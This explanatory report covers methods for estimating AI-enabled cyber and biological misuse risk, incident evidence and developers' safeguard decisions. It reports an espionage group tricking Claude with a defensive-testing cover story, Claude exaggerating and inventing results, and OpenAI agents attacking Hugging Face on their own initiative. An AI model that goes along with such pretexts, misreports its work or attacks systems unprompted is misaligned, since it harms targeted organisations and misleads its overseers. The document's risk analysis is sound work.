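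The two benchmarks were also a poor match for some parts of an attack. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information). For ransom negotiations it used Cybench, reasoning that the benchmark includes cryptography tasks and that better encryption might affect what victims pay. SaferAI describes this connection as weak, and several of its human experts said they found it hard to draw any conclusion about negotiation from the benchmark.

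### Forecasts of biological risk

Data on biological attacks are much scarcer than data on ransomware, so researchers rely even more on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised this estimate for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, in some cases also considering new safeguards.

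| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines safeguards against misuse of AI models with a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. Screening restricts access to a complementary asset. The experts evidently thought that attackers with AI help would still need to get materials or get past a model's safeguards, though the combined figure doesn't show how much each measure contributes.

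Most survey participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that AI had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5% a year, not 0.3%.

A later panel put the risk lower. In the survey that accompanied Active Site's laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar event: an outbreak, including one that began by accident, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though o3 had met the earlier condition months before. The two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that experts' predictions of how they would interpret a test result are a poor guide to what experts believe once the result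 arrives.

The later panel's answers also varied widely around the 0.3% median, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

The same forecasters predicted the trial itself poorly. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% would with AI models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, despite knowing the laboratory work best. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between groups could partly be chance.

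Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to consider a more worrying trial result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only roughly double the risk. That seems reasonable, since laboratory skill is only one obstacle and few people want to cause an epidemic.

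### From a trial result to expected deaths

A formula can make the same reasoning explicit. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of education
- the share of them who could make a suitable virus in a laboratory
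- the share whom the authorities would still catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

He considers an AI that enables an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that can help design a satisfactory attack plan. A randomized trial would test the AI's effect on people's ability to make the virus, and an expert panel would judge its help with planning, so assessors could in principle use real results in the risk estimate.

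Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year without such an AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and a 1.0% chance with it (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave slightly lower medians of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it.

The overlap between the two ranges does not by itself cast doubt on the increase, because much of the uncertainty concerns factors that are the same with and without AI, such as how many people an epidemic would kill. If that number is too high, it inflates both estimates by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

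Righetti also leaves some resources implicit, grouping people by education but including no separate parameter for money, premises or materials. These can affect the result only through the other parameters, such as how many people could make the virus or would try. An assessor who entered the result of a trial that supplied a laboratory would therefore have to adjust it downwards.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

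The small number of experts is the most obvious weakness and among the hardest to fix, because few people know both AI and cybersecurity well and SaferAI's questions were laborious. Broader subjects allow much larger panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, but two years in a relevant AI research or governance role was enough to qualify. Such a panel can compare broad dangers, though many of its members would have little basis for judging how often a ransomware gang gets past a company's login system.

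The steps of an attack are also correlated. A company that neglects its security is likely to be weak at several steps, so an attacker who gets through the first has probably found an easier target than average. Multiplying the chances of success at each step against an average company would underestimate the overall chance of success. SaferAI tries to avoid this by asking people to estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the previous one succeeded. But people still have to make the adjustment in their heads, and SaferAI's baselines draw partly on industry-wide averages. The method also treats every step as a complete success or failure, so it doesn't account for a clumsy break-in that works but makes discovery more likely later.

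SaferAI does not model how defenders would respond, including by using AI themselves, which probably makes its estimates too high. It also worries that people find it hard to account for very rare, very costly attacks, which could make the estimates too low. The method also doesn't fit attacks that nobody carries out today well. If no amateurs currently attack the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and experts have no existing rate to adjust.

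Critics of quantification worry that a precise figure looks more certain than it is. Terrorism researchers have long had this debate, and Righetti notes that specialists with similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. One compromise, which Murray and colleagues discuss, is to sort risks into bands that each span at least a factor of ten. Bands suit the quality of the evidence better, but a company may want to know whether a new model doubles the risk, and bands could hide a change of that size.

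The main reply to the critics is that explicit numbers let people see where they disagree. Someone who thinks SaferAI's $102 million is wrong can object to a particular entry in the calculation, such as the assumption that only 30% of victims pay. Righetti has put his model online so that readers can enter their own assumptions. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" might disagree about its size by a factor of 100 without realizing it. This is a good argument for publishing the calculation, but it does not make the final figure more accurate.

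Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be proved wrong, which helps people improve them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays level, the model needs to be revised. This should work for large effects in cybercrime, but smaller ones would be hard to detect because the figures already fluctuate so much. In one survey that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a single year.

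Experience is much less useful in biology. Most decades would pass without a large human-caused epidemic whether the true risk were 1.5% a year or 0.3%. The absence of an epidemic could therefore be evidence against very high estimates, but finding out which of these two figures is closer to the truth would take far too long.

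## Judging whether a published assessment holds up

Cyberattacks are common enough that outsiders can compare an assessment with the resources real attackers had and what they did. This check is barely possible in biology. Outsiders can also look at how much a developer disclosed about its tests and whether its decision made sense given what it knew at the time.

### Who did what in a state-backed campaign

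In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude in a spying operation against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how people and Claude divided the work.

| Stage | What people supplied | What Claude did |
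|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Targets, a software framework and a cover story about defensive testing | Very little |
| Finding a way in | Approval to attack | Studied several targets at once, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them |
| Inside the network | Approval to use stolen passwords | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened |
| Taking data | The final choice of what to take | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
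| Afterwards | Apparently, other teams to keep using the access | Wrote detailed records of the operation |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but a reader could easily mistake this share of the labour for a share of the credit. Although the operators spent little time on each attack, they chose the targets, built the framework and tricked the model into cooperating. The percentage also doesn't measure uplift. Measuring uplift would require knowing how well a state group with its own hackers would have done without Claude.

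The framework connected Claude to ordinary security tools, most of them open source. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that the operators put their effort into connecting these tools to the model, not into unusual malware. A test at the time that gave Claude the tools but not a framework like this one would probably have understated what this group could do. A test without human helpers could have understated it too, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. People had to check its claims, and Irregular says this slowed the campaign. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

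A year later, attackers no longer had to build the framework themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that free software now reproduces much of it, and that every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted this way of working. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are, but they are evidence that a complementary asset can become easy to obtain within a year. An assessor who still leaves it out of a test is assuming that attackers have only the resources they had in 2025.

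### A theft in which the victim supplied the AI

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to the exchange's timeline, reported in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the breach began in June and grew through September and October, exposing the systems of engineers who develop Binance's cryptocurrency wallets, and the theft itself took minutes.

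Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal Binance AI tool. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, also reports that the AI tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI.

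If Segal is right, the theft mostly belongs in the baseline, the harm that attackers cause without AI of their own, and counting every attack "involving AI" as evidence of uplift would misclassify it. The case also shows a gap in the usual tests. They give the model a network to attack but rarely put another company's AI assistant inside it, while a real attacker who gets into a company may find an AI tool that already has access to its systems.

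The attackers also had patience and a convincing pretext, and a model's score would measure neither. But this account comes mainly from Binance, which has lost $6.3 billion and so has some reason to stress how elaborate the attack was.

### How much attackers' skill still matters

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, studied logs that attackers' AI tools had left on computers. It found that what attackers could do with AI depended largely on their existing skill. Novices made malicious software that technically worked, but it did little and they struggled to improve it. Skilled attackers used the same kind of help to build sophisticated systems. Safeguards rarely stopped anyone for long, even though the attackers used no elaborate tricks to get past them.

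Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts seems to point the other way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account a risk score and found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The two studies measured different things. Cisco Talos looked at what attackers managed to build. The Anthropic score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so someone with working malware and no victims can still score highly. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Both findings could therefore be true if unskilled people now ask models for dangerous work about as readily as skilled people do, but get worse results.

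The same study can be used to check cyber ranges against what attackers do with models. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used a model to move between machines inside a network, while 69% used one to develop attack tools. Ranges such as Zero Energy therefore test something that few of these attackers used Claude to do. That may be changing, as the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

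### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

Another possible check is the number of software flaws that attackers use. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

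That suggests finding flaws is not the main thing holding attackers back. In July, Poireault (2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). An assessment that relies on how many new flaws a model discovers may therefore overstate how much the model would help attackers.

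If attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in both years, the number they exploited still rose because the total grew, from about 670 of the flaws from 2025 to about 1,400 of those from 2026. Google's figures are much lower, presumably because it counts differently, but they have also risen. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google thinks attackers are getting faster at using flaws that are already public.

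The share of registered flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and their exploitation, omits it by design. The number of registered flaws has grown partly because more organizations can now register them, which would lower the share even if attackers were just as active as before. The share also excludes attacks that need no software flaw, such as those that use a stolen password.

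### Why incident data are incomplete

The clearest evidence of how attackers use AI comes from developers' logs, but each developer sees only how its own models are used, as Anthropic acknowledges about the 2025 campaign. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* explains that attackers can run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, where no developer sees them, or split an attack between several companies' models so that each company sees only a fragment. Developers also publish findings only when it suits them.

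Investigators who examine a victim's computers often cannot tell whether AI was involved. Usually only the victim and its contractors have the evidence, and most attacks never become public. The US Department of Justice found that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Criminals discuss AI on underground forums, but the most skilled groups rarely do.

These gaps bias the evidence in both directions. Cisco Talos could study these attackers only because they left logs behind, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Companies that choose their most striking cases for publication, as Anthropic did, make the typical attack look worse than it is. Incident reports are therefore much better evidence that something is possible than of how often it happens.

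They can also go out of date within weeks. In September 2026 Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. Martin reported in a later article that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that basic security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It also described the attackers' AI frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so it may have missed quieter ones.

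Biology has hardly any incidents to compare. An Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. A blocked attempt shows that someone was interested, but not whether they had a laboratory or would have succeeded.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

When few incidents exist to check an assessment against, readers depend on what the developer discloses about its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for these disclosures in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. The team consulted 23 outside experts, including some at AI companies.

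STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Several of them help a reader judge how closely a test resembles an attack:

- which threat model the test relates to
- which results would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability
- which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
- who the humans in any comparison were
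- what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

STREAM requires the threat model to state the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI abilities that cause concern. It does not require a description of the attacker's money, premises, materials, staff or time. Such resources come up only in its sample text, which describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A developer could give the type of attacker as "novices" and meet the minimum. To earn full credit, it would also have to mention any major limitation, such as a difference between the ability it measured and the real-world one. The developer could include the lack of a laboratory as a limitation if it considers that major.

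Developers must also publish at least one example question, which can show what resources a test assumes an attacker has. One of STREAM's samples tells the model to assume access to a high-containment laboratory, which the attacker with $15,000 in the other sample would be unlikely to have. The two samples illustrate different criteria and may not be meant to describe the same attacker, but a reader who found both in a real report should ask the developer how they fit together.

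STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks by describing a bad test perfectly. This limit is reasonable because outsiders can criticize a bad test only if they know what it involved. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and it confirms this in the report. Readers then have to trust that body's judgement.

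### What developers' biological tests covered

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the published biological tests of eight AI developers. The review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, gives enough detail to compare three of them.

| Developer | Model | Biological tests reported | Share that were benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10 | About 40% |
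| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 | About 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | About 80% |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reported four benchmarks, but benchmarks make up a smaller share of Anthropic's tests because it also ran more tests of other kinds. The percentages are therefore of limited use on their own. As far as Epoch AI knew, four of the other developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about biological testing.

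Benchmarks were the easiest tests for outsiders to interpret because they could at least see sample questions. But models were nearing perfect scores on most public benchmarks, and both Epoch AI and SecureBio consider benchmarks better for ruling out danger than for establishing it.

The other tests were more varied but harder to judge. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic had not published the scoring system or said whether scores could go above 100%. Explaining the scale would hardly have helped an attacker, so secrecy doesn't seem a good reason for leaving it out.

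As far as Epoch AI could tell, the tests covered access to laboratories and equipment "only marginally at best", perhaps through questions in a planning exercise about how to obtain them. The objection to this criticism is that many people already have access to suitable premises.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

These gaps remained when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons such as pandemic viruses. Anthropic did not claim that Claude Opus 4 could do this. It called the step precautionary and provisional because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

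In the system card, the report it published with the model, Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and wrote that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It had also funded longer studies of how laboratory skills and tacit knowledge affect the risk.

Epoch AI concluded that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out. These conclusions are consistent, since a company needs less evidence to take a reversible precaution than to establish that a danger exists.

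Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models from about the same time, appeared nine months later and found no significant effect on novices. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. If Anthropic had waited for the trial, Claude Opus 4 would have had weaker protection for nine months, and the question would still have been open.

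### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, "with the right tools and access".

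Those words matter a great deal for judging the risk, but OpenAI's announcement does not list the tools or say which attackers would have them. It also does not explain "access", which could mean a position inside the target's network or permission to use the model with fewer restrictions. The second meaning is at least relevant, because the published benchmark results are for the version of Astra available to approved defenders, not the one ordinary users get.

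The evidence for Astra's ability is strong. It scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

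All of this concerns breaking into software that the testers had in front of them, so it provides little evidence about choosing a target, staying hidden or profiting from an intrusion. AISI's later runs on Zero Energy partly filled this gap by testing a long attack on a whole network, but nobody was defending the network.

The Critical designation can still be correct, because the threshold concerns what the model can do. OpenAI also wanted protection against Astra attacking systems on its own initiative, as its agents had done to Hugging Face in July, and that danger doesn't depend on any criminal's budget or staff. Outside readers should not treat "Critical" as an estimate of how many attacks will follow.

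### Too cautious or not cautious enough?

The main argument for precaution is that a developer who waits for clear signs of harm will probably act too late. Safeguards take months to develop, but only about two months separated Martin's report of no comparable rise in attacks from the NCSC's report of a marked rise. Developers may also have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result slows down a release. Epoch AI suggests that readers might trust outside testers more for this reason.

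Precautions hinder some people who are trying to make systems safer. OpenAI expected its checks on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. Sceptics can also reasonably point to the NCSC's observation that attackers are not exploiting new weaknesses. If most attacks succeed because basic security was neglected, a model that can break into a hardened browser may not change them much for now.

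Sceptics made a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that observers questioned Anthropic's motives, the importance of the flaws the model had found, and whether smaller models could have found them too. A company can benefit from making its product sound powerful, so it may exaggerate a model's capabilities as well as underreport them.

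Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Later figures fit the second finding. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 recorded flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, although some flaws Anthropic has reported may not have public records yet.

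On this evidence, restricting Mythos was easier to justify by its skill at exploiting flaws than by its skill at finding them. Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, so other models would probably have caught up by about November. The restriction could therefore give defenders extra time but not lasting protection.

Anthropic's September report found no malicious use of its Mythos or Fable models, apart from one case of someone illicitly using a model's outputs to train another. Anthropic had restricted one of these models and put strong safeguards on the others, so the lack of misuse may only show that the precautions worked, rather than that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, as sceptics could conclude.
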